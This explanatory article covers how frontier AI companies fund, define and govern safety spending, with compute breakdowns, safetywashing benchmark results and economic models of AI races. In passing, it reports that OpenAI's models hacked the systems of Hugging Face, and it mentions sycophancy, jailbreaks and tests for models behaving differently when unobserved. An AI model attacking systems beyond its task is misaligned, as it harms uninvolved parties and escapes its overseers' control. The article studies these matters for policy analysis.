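# Safety budgets and executive oversight in AI companies

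## How an AI company is funded, staffed and governed

The safety budget of an AI company is the computing power, staff time and money it devotes to finding out whether its models could cause serious harm and to making that harm less likely. Executives set this budget, a board of directors oversees the executives, and the public learns little about the result. The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the maker of Grok.

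For years, outsiders knew the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly from press leaks and estimates. In October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement (S-1), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Readers can now check several of the estimates below against it.

### Compute and its three uses

A frontier developer's largest expense is compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* describes as the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train AI models and run them for customers. The most visible use is inference, which means running a model to respond to customers, such as when someone asks ChatGPT or Claude a question. Capability research, which aims to make models more able, takes up a great deal more. Safety research, which aims to make models less likely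 to cause serious harm or to find out whether they could, also needs chips. "Research compute" covers both kinds of research and the training of new models.

The same chips can serve customers, run capability experiments and run safety experiments. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic also described itself as working in "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", so any chip time used for safety experiments is unavailable to paying customers and capability experiments.

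Finance chiefs describe the shortage in much the same way. Observer reported in May 2026 that Sarah Friar of OpenAI saw "not a lot of compute in 2026", and that Krishna Rao of Anthropic spends 30 to 40 percent of his time on decisions about compute. Rao has to guess demand well in advance, and the company overspends if he buys too much or turns customers away if he buys too little.

A company can buy only a limited amount of extra compute at short notice. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and when demand exceeds supply it rents short-term compute, typically at a higher price per unit. Over a few months, the total is therefore nearly fixed, and giving safety more compute means giving something else less or paying a cloud provider a premium. Over two years, the company has much more freedom to increase the total.

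### Where the money goes

*In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, breaks down the spending of three developers. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that listed their shares in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For the third, Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on projections that the news site The Information reported near the end of 2025, and could not separate staff costs from other costs.

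| Company and period | Total expenses | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7bn | $4.1bn (42%) | $2.7bn (28%) | $2.9bn with other costs (30%) | counted with staff |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314m | $142m (45%) | $38m (12%) | $48m (15%) | $86m (27%) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312m | $183m (59%) | $9m (3%) | $72m (23%) | $48m (15%) |

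Compute makes up 70% of the total at Anthropic, 62% at Z.ai and 57% at MiniMax. The two compute figures for Anthropic add up to $6.8 billion, fairly close to the $7.3 billion that the company's draft prospectus later gave for the year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Staff is the smaller expense at all three companies, even though they pay some of the highest salaries in technology. A count of safety researchers therefore leaves out compute, which is probably the larger expense in safety work too, and two teams of equal size can have very different numbers of chips.

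OpenAI's division of compute between research and customers is better documented, and it has shifted. Epoch AI estimated the split for 2024 from figures that OpenAI had shared with investors and that journalists later saw: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research compute expense over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Adding training brings research compute to $5 billion of a $6.8 billion bill, or 74%. The share would be 69% without the adjustment and 77% with a three-year spread, so the assumption has a modest effect.

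The effects of two other weaknesses are harder to measure. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so the fourth-quarter figures were forecasts, and the inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Three quarters is still a fair estimate for OpenAI's own bill that year.

For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split between research and inference. Epoch's other figures are consistent with this. It had reported a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute that year, and it describes the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 as about triple the 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 total near $17 billion, of which research would be a little over half. Research compute nearly doubled in dollars while its share fell from three quarters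 to a half, so anyone quoting a share of compute, for safety or for anything else, needs to state the total and the year.

Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as trial runs, generating artificial training data and basic research. A safety experiment at such a company therefore competes for money mostly with other experiments, and only occasionally with a large final training run.

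Anthropic's division of compute spending has moved the other way. Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude took perhaps another $640 million. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from at least 52%. Including internal use makes this figure hard to interpret, because it counts a salesperson drafting an email with Claude together with a researcher running an experiment. The chip shortage also limited spending on customers. Total compute spending keeps growing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

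None of these breakdowns lists safety separately. Most safety research is presumably counted under research compute, together with capability research, so we can't tell how much is spent on each.

### What safety staff do

Safety researchers spend most of their day programming and reading. Before a release, some staff give the new model tasks that would help a person break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and record how far it gets. Others try to persuade it to do things it was trained to refuse. Some researchers change the training itself and check whether the resulting model deceives its users less often, or whether it behaves the same when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Others study the numbers a model computes as it produces answers and look for clues to how it reached them. Engineers build filters and monitors that run alongside the finished product. Staff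 also write up the results and argue with the product team when a bad result threatens a launch date.

Nearly all of this needs compute. One test may mean running the model thousands of times, and a filter uses compute for as long as the product is on sale. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules. In *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, the blogger Askayo (2026) reports that the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's own early evaluation, but required meaningful extra compute and led to some extra refusals of harmless requests. An accountant could reasonably record the expense of running such a filter as part of serving customers, in which case a figure for safety research alone would leave it out. People also disagree about what else to count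 as safety spending.

Companies connect this work to product decisions through published safety frameworks and risk reports. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. In a risk report, a company assesses the risks from its models and the measures against them. According to Askayo, Anthropic commits in its policy to publishing a risk report every three to six months and allows for external review.

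### Independent companies and units of larger groups

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies. According to Epoch AI, they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. They need a great deal of outside money to do this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers now plan infrastructure that costs far more than they earn. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and has postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

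Most of that money is already committed. Anthropic has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all of it for compute and related infrastructure, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Its suppliers Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all bought shares in a private sale alongside the public one. The Hindustan Times notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it.

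The other three developers belong to larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company; Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta; and SpaceXAI is part of the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. The parent company can fund research from advertising or satellite revenue, so the unit does not have to raise money itself, but outsiders find it harder to tell what resources the unit has. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a standard Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's unit and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Even if they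 knew what share of DeepMind's compute went to safety, they could not calculate the amount to within a factor of two.

In a passage of its registration statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX described training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity at its Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX's management therefore decides how many chips go to its own models and how many to a direct competitor. The safety researchers at SpaceXAI also depend on that decision, though indirectly.

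### Who decides what

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, and has a legal duty to monitor the company's central risks. The chief executive runs the business and decides the largest allocations, above all how much compute goes to products and how much is left for research. Research leaders then divide their share among their teams, and the head of a safety team competes with other team heads for a portion. Shareholders learn very little about these decisions. For example, Anthropic's S-1 does not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

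An AI lab owned by a larger company has another layer of management above its own. The head of Google DeepMind answers to the management of Alphabet, whose board also oversees search, advertising and cloud businesses. Nobody can buy shares in DeepMind alone or vote on who runs it.

The independent companies have unusual governance arrangements. A non-profit foundation oversees OpenAI. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote either group, as The Tech Portal explains. Anthropic, which is registered in Delaware, is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its purpose includes the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic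 IPO storylines to watch* (2026). That wording allows a large safety budget but does not specify an amount.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff about how fast the company's research was moving. METR published its findings in November. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review dealt with the pace of development. For safety budgets, outsiders mostly have to rely on what a company tells them, so it is hard to check whether it spends what it says. The people who provide that information also decide how to allocate the company's computing chips.

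## What counts as safety spending

Safety spending means all the compute, staff time and money that a company uses for safety research, testing, safeguards and related work. A company can define "related work" broadly enough to include its lawyers or narrowly enough to count only a few researchers. The safety share also depends on the total used to calculate it, which could be research compute, all compute, all staff or the whole budget. Because of these choices, two honest estimates for the same company can differ by a factor of eight.

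### The parts of a safety budget

Nearly everyone would count alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intended, as safety spending. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a model, is usually counted too. Both can go on for years without changing anything a customer would notice.

Companies need to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to know which safeguards a model needs. The tests themselves don't make the model safer, and if a bad result changes no decision, the company has paid for information it didn't use. Anthropic counts evaluations as safety work, along with alignment and interpretability, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

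Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest with its users. A company can do this in the same training run that makes the model helpful, so someone has to judge how much of the run's cost counts as safety spending.

Filters and monitors need more compute as sales grow. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, with misuse filters on their own line, separate from research and development.

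Information security is harder to classify. It protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief could run the stolen model without any filters, which is a good reason to count security as safety spending. But the theft would also give a competitor the company's most valuable asset, so a company with no interest in safety would still pay for security. Policy work is also hard to classify, because the staff who write the safety framework may share a department with the lobbyists who oppose a safety law, and a single figure for "policy" would include both.

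### One company, seven percentages

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 600 for research and 400 for serving customers. Of the research units, 12 go to alignment research, 18 to dangerous-capability tests and 30 to safety training. Of the units for serving customers, 20 go to monitoring.

| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share of research compute (600) | Share of all compute (1,000) |
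|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 12 | 2% | 1.2% |
| Alignment research and tests | 30 | 5% | 3% |
| Alignment research, tests and safety training | 60 | 10% | 6% |
| All of these and monitoring | 80 | does not apply | 8% |

The company could truthfully announce any of these seven percentages without changing how it allocates its compute. It would be an easy mistake to divide all 80 units by the 600 research units and announce 13 percent, but the 80 units include monitoring, which runs on compute outside the 600.

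Counting idle chips in the total slightly lowers the percentage a company reports. Dean and Larsen set aside 7 percent for idle chips in an illustrative disclosure. If the company in the example owned another 70 idle units and included them in its total, its 8 percent would become 7.5 percent.

The share can also change without anyone making a decision about safety. If customers double their use, serving them takes 800 units and monitoring takes 40. Safety spending on the broadest definition rises from 80 units to 100, but its share of all compute falls from 8 percent to about 7, so a company and its critics could accurately describe the same change in opposite ways.

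News reports can quickly drop the definitions behind safety figures. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covered, among other things, how the company divides its compute. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety accounted for about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research in a sample week, and 12 percent of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". A reader could easily take that to mean a share of all the company's compute, spent on monitoring alone.

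### Compute, people, money and time

Compute is probably the easiest unit for a company to report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that frontier developers already track it closely, because they have to plan and reserve hardware months before a large training run. Sorting that compute into categories is harder. Chan and colleagues warn that companies' figures may not be comparable, because companies organise their research differently and may define the categories differently.

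Compute is also a poor measure of some kinds of safety work. Ten researchers who spend a month reading and discussing transcripts use hardly any. Infobae reports that Anthropic made this point about its own figures, saying that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model. Efficiency gains distort the measure further, because a team that learns to run its tests on half the chips will appear half as committed to safety.

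A headcount of safety staff includes the researchers who read transcripts but misses the product engineer who spends every Friday on safeguards. Anthropic has responded to such counts by saying that safety is not confined to one team. Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how researchers divide their time, which would capture such part-time work, though they concede that staff may object on privacy grounds and that hours are a poor measure of the quality of the work. A headcount also treats a new graduate and a research leader alike unless the company reports seniority.

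AI agents are making headcount a less useful measure of safety spending. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times. If a team of five directs 500 agents on safety experiments, a staff list counts only the five people.

Measuring safety work in money lets a company add salaries, chips and outside contractors together, but the total also changes with prices. If the company pays extra to rent chips at short notice, its safety budget grows even though it runs the same test. The budget also grows when the company outbids a rival for a well-known researcher, whether or not that person gets more done there.

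Delaying a model for safety reasons costs a company money that its accounts don't record. If the company holds back a model for a month to finish its tests, it loses whatever the model would have earned, and perhaps some customers to a competitor. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause may have cost OpenAI more than some of its safety teams do, but a safety share based on compute or staff would leave it out. Delays are also hard to attribute to safety. A failed safety test, a shortage of chips and an unfinished product may all delay the same launch, and executives then have some freedom to choose which reason they give.

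Outsiders can't see most of this spending, so some count publications instead. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorts company publications by topic. A commenter objected that the companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. If so, the share of their publications that is about safety is weak evidence of how much of their total research is.

### Resources and authority

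A safety team can have plenty of chips and staff and still be unable to stop a release. One company might have 200 safety researchers who send the chief executive a report before each launch, while another has 20 who must sign off before a product can launch. The first company spends more on safety by every unit above, even though the second gives its researchers more power over what it sells.

Chan and colleagues draw a related distinction between a company's "oversight capacity" for AI research and the oversight it achieves. Oversight capacity is the company's ability to understand and control the work, including its staff and monitoring tools. A company may have this capacity but fail to use it because of the expense or through negligence. They also warn that formal rules can mislead, since managers may grant exceptions easily and people may approve requests with little scrutiny. The signatures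 at the second company could be given with little scrutiny too.

A safety team needs resources as well as authority. If it can block a launch but has no chips to test the model, it has to approve or block the launch without test results of its own. A budget figure is therefore useful, but it should be reported alongside who can delay a release, on what evidence, and who can overrule them.

### Spillover and the hard cases

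Safety work often makes a model more capable or easier to sell. In economic models, this spillover is one reason a company might pay for safety unprompted. It is also the main reason people disagree about what counts as safety spending.

Training from human feedback is the best-known case of spending that serves both safety and the product. People compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The method made models less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers, and it also made them much better assistants. One way to classify the expense is to ask whether a company with no interest in safety would have paid for it. By that standard, most of it is ordinary product development, because the product is far less useful without this training. Only the extras, such as paying people to write and judge dangerous requests, count as safety.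 The standard works fairly well for payments to people but less well for spending on chips, because a single training run uses all the comparisons together.

A jailbreak filter, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, is harder to classify when the company could not sell the product without it. If business customers refuse to buy the model without the filter, it is a product feature. If customers don't care, and the company holds the product back because of its own safety framework, the filter is a safety expense, since the company would save money by dropping the framework. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would have to know why the company could not sell the product without the filter, and the compute records don't contain that information.

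Interpretability work can change category after it is finished. Suppose a researcher builds a tool to look for signs of deception in a model, and a year later a product team uses it to find out why the model keeps switching languages mid-answer. It seems sensible to classify work by what people were trying to do at the time, which would make the researcher's year safety research and the product team's week bug fixing. But this gives companies an obvious loophole, because almost anyone can describe an intention in terms of safety.

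Rules based on effects close that loophole but create others. According to The Business Times, Anthropic classifies compute as capability work if it advances safety and capability equally, and calls its figures conservative for that reason. Someone still has to decide what "equally" means, and a project that advances safety slightly more than capability presumably counts entirely as safety work. Dean and Larsen would go further and count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, whatever its effect on safety. Their rule excludes training from human feedback from safety spending, and also excludes the interpretability tool once it starts improving the product. In the 1,000-unit example, it would probably exclude the 30 units of safety training too, and the safety share of research compute would fall from 10 percent to 5.

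### Do safety scores merely track capability?

Classifying work as safety spending by its effects requires measuring them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves a model's safety no more than its other qualities. For example, a company would be safetywashing if it trained a larger model, saw its "truthfulness" score go up and reported this as progress on safety.

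The test has two steps. Ren and colleagues first gave each model a general capability score. They collected its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most. The score of model *i* is

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, b_{ij}$$

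where *b* is its standardised result on benchmark *j* and *w* is the weight of that benchmark. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.

In the second step, Ren and colleagues ranked 26 chat models by capability and again by a safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. They treated anything below 40 percent as low.

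| Safety benchmark | What earns a higher score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that match people's preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round the rules | −31.4% |
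| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The MT-Bench result means that a company that uses human feedback to train its model towards what people like will mostly look as if it had trained a more capable model. The results at the bottom of the table show that more capable models flattered their users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so a company can't rely on capability research to make its models safer in general.

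The correlations don't show that the money spent on a high-scoring safety method was wasted. They compare different models, while a safety team usually wants to know whether its method improves one particular model, a distinction Ren and colleagues discuss. The Brier score, which reflects both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy, can be a fair way to compare two methods on one model. Across language models it correlates with accuracy at 95.5 percent, so a company could improve its score by training a more accurate model and announce that the model's confidence had become more reliable. Researchers could agree to hold the model constant, but Ren and colleagues report that such norms have been weak and that later work often ignored them.

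The sample was also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 80 percent is compatible with a true value from about 60 to 90 percent. That range assumes the models are independent, but several came from the same families. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, one measure's correlation with a general knowledge test fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across twenty.

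A low correlation proves little on its own, because a benchmark of random noise would have one too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label rank models in similar ways, while those with the same safety label often don't. Two tests of "refusal" can give different results about which model is better. This may be because safety has many separate components, and the paper does not treat the differences as a sign of bad tests. The choice of test can therefore determine what a safety budget appears to have achieved.

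More capable models can also need more safety spending just to remain as safe as earlier ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A company might double its safety budget, spend it well and still release a more dangerous product than it did the year before.

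Ren and colleagues also describe how ordinary research gets labeled as safety research. Readers tend to accept a paper as safety research if it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher, even when another team could have published nearly the same paper as capability research. Calculating safety's share of spending by which team did the work has the same weakness.

### Narrow and broad definitions

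The main argument for a narrow definition is that once a safety share affects a company's reputation or legal duties, managers have a reason to relabel other work as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a rule that would still slow AI progress if companies adjusted or renamed their projects to get round it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. But they reject the simplest robust rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, partly because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety.

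Westover and Sheffield, like Dean and Larsen, are trying to limit capability research. For that purpose, a definition that misses half of the useful safety work does limited damage. It does more if the public uses the resulting safety share to judge how much a company cares about safety. A company might discover a training method that makes its models much safer and slightly more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, adopting the method could lower the company's safety share, and a rival that pays for safety research with no practical use would look better.

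Ren and colleagues instead ask whether work improves safety disproportionately, so a method with a large effect on safety and a small effect on capability would still qualify. This test is closer to what most people mean by safety research, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to measure and compare both effects, and the benchmarks for doing so have the problems described above.

A broad definition includes the filters and monitors meant to stop dangerous answers from reaching current customers. It would be strange to leave these out when judging whether a product is safe to use. But a broad figure grows with sales and includes much that the company would have bought anyway, so it is a poor measure of how much profit or speed executives have given up for safety.

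A company could publish enough figures for readers to apply whichever definition they prefer. In the 1,000-unit example, six numbers are enough to calculate every percentage in the table: 12, 18, 30 and 20 for the parts, and 600 and 400 for the totals. Companies have a reason to keep such numbers private, since Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive information that shows competitors how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. But a company could publish each part as a percentage of a total, and say what the total covers without revealing its size.

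## How much a company has reason to spend on safety

Most economic models of the AI race predict that companies will spend less on safety than society would choose. Safety work uses compute and staff that could have gone toward releasing the next model sooner, and the company that releases first expects to earn more. If an AI model causes serious harm, much of the harm falls on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. A company that looks after its own returns therefore weighs the whole gain from speed against only part of the harm, and it spends less on safety than it would if it bore all of the harm.

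### Testing the argument

A company's compute is nearly fixed for months at a time, so extra safety work has to displace something. The company can take the chips from serving customers instead of from capability research, which loses some sales but doesn't delay its next model. Some safety work also pays for itself. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. The paper uses "safety tax" to mean the extra cost of deploying a system that respects human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't. In a market like the one for self-driving cars, this tax is small or even negative.

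AI customers pay for reliability too, but mainly for the kind that protects them. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak the bank's files, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. So customer demand probably supports some parts of a safety budget well and others hardly at all. That demand may also change as companies look for ways to make a profit. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, expects that different commercial strategies could raise or lower the demand for safety and security.

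It is harder to establish how much a company gains by being early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan chose this number to make the companies in his model put half their compute into capability research, so it doesn't measure any real market. Being early can also have drawbacks. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to deploy too soon, especially when their technologies are similar, but that companies may also wait to learn from a rival's release. This second effect concerns the release of products, so a company that lets a rival release first can still be racing to develop its technology.

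A company that causes an incident bears only some of the damage. OpenAI lost training time after its models hacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was harmed too and had done nothing to provoke the attack. Legal liability can narrow the gap between the damage a company causes and the damage it bears by making it compensate outsiders. Liability works best when victims can show which model harmed them and the company can afford to pay. It works badly for the very largest disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth.

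*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the worst disasters don't restrain companies at all. It assumes that a catastrophe would ruin every competitor, whoever caused it, so a company faces the same loss whether it races or holds back, and the loss doesn't affect its choice. This holds only if the company's choice has no effect on the chance of a catastrophe, which is hard to believe of an industry with about five frontier developers. Gan more plausibly assumes that each company considers its own potential loss and ignores its rivals' losses, so each of three equal companies counts a third of the hazard that its speed adds. That calculation still excludes harm to people who don't own an AI company.

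Staff can push in the other direction, because experienced researchers are scarce and can leave. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. They also asked for an international effort, which suggests that they didn't expect their own employers to slow down alone.

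Companies therefore have reasons to spend on safety, and for some products those reasons may be enough. The reasons are weakest when the victims would be strangers to the company and the damage would be too large for anyone to pay for.

### A race in one equation

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how competition alone can lead companies to underspend on safety. Suppose *n* identical firms compete for a prize worth 1. Each firm puts a fraction *x* of its effort into speed and the rest, 1 − *x*, into safety. Its chance of winning is its speed effort divided by the total speed effort of all firms. The winner collects the prize only if its system proves safe, which happens with probability 1 − *x*.

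If the other firms' speed efforts add up to *S*, one firm's expected payoff is

$$u = \frac{x}{x+S}\,(1-x)$$

More speed raises the first factor and lowers the second. The firm does best where a little more speed no longer changes its payoff, so we set the derivative with respect to *x* to zero:

$$(1-2x)(x+S) - x(1-x) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad S - 2Sx - x^2 = 0$$

All the firms are alike, so in equilibrium they choose the same *x* and *S* equals (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this and dividing by *x* gives

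$$(n-1) - 2(n-1)x - x = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{n-1}{2n-1}$$

The chance of a safe outcome is 1 − *x*, or *n*/(2*n* − 1).

| Firms | Effort on speed | Chance of a safe outcome | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff if all put almost nothing into speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 (67%) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 3/5 (60%) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4/9 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.11 | 0.20 |

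Adding more firms makes the race more dangerous, although the chance of a safe outcome never falls below one half. The last two columns show that racing also hurts the firms themselves. If two firms both slowed down almost completely, the prize would be nearly certain and each would have an even chance of winning it.

Two firms can't easily keep an agreement to limit the effort they put into speed. Suppose both promise to limit it to 1 percent, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.495. If one firm secretly raises its speed effort to 9 percent, it will win nine times out of ten, and its expected payoff will rise to about 0.82.

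Liability helps in this example. If a firm that wins with an unsafe system has to pay damages equal to the prize, the factor 1 − *x* becomes 1 − 2*x*, and every firm halves its speed effort. The chance of a safe outcome rises from 67 to 83 percent with two firms and from 56 to 78 percent with five.

In the example, speed matters only for beating rivals, so a firm without competitors would put almost all its effort into safety. This is an exaggeration, because a real company would still want to finish, and society might want the product too. The example also understates the harm an unsafe system could do, since the only loss it includes is the winner's prize. It assumes a straight-line link between effort and safety mainly to keep the algebra short.

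### What researchers' models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this kind. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In the model, extra teams increase the danger, as in the example above, and so does enmity, meaning how much each team would mind another team winning. Both effects are strongest when taking risks matters more than skill.

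Enmity between firms makes a safe outcome less likely. In the two-firm example, a firm that loses gets nothing, even if the winner acts safely. If each firm valued a rival's safe win at half the prize, both would put 20 percent of their effort into speed instead of 33 percent, and the chance of a safe outcome would rise from 67 to 80 percent. A company whose leaders think a rival's win would be disastrous therefore has more reason to cut corners on safety, even if they think so because they worry about the rival's safety.

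*Racing to the Precipice* concludes that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much caution it would have to give up to catch up. But in later work summarised by Jensen and colleagues, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities reduces risk in most cases. The exception is a fiercely competitive race in which cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

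Jensen and colleagues also look at what happens when chips become cheaper. In their model, companies buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

where the two *X* terms are the compute spent on safety and on performance, *p* is performance, and *A* and *B* are productivity constants. The exponents α and β say how quickly each kind of compute pays off. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

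If a company doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute, *s*, the odds of avoiding disaster, is multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. They fall in the second case because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when identical companies choose their own spending, so cheaper compute improves safety if θ is below α/β and worsens it if θ is above. A company could therefore become more dangerous even if it spends more on safety every year and keeps its safety share constant.

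Jensen and colleagues also asked whom a government should subsidise. A large enough subsidy to one company makes the outcome almost certainly safe, since that company no longer has to worry about its rivals. Smaller subsidies can backfire. Helping a company that is only somewhat more cautious than the others often reduces overall safety, partly because its rivals cut corners to keep up. The researchers got these results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of parameters, and they say the results are not strict mathematical proofs. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for a frontier model, so the condition is more useful for understanding the problem than for setting a budget.

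*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI as long as there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

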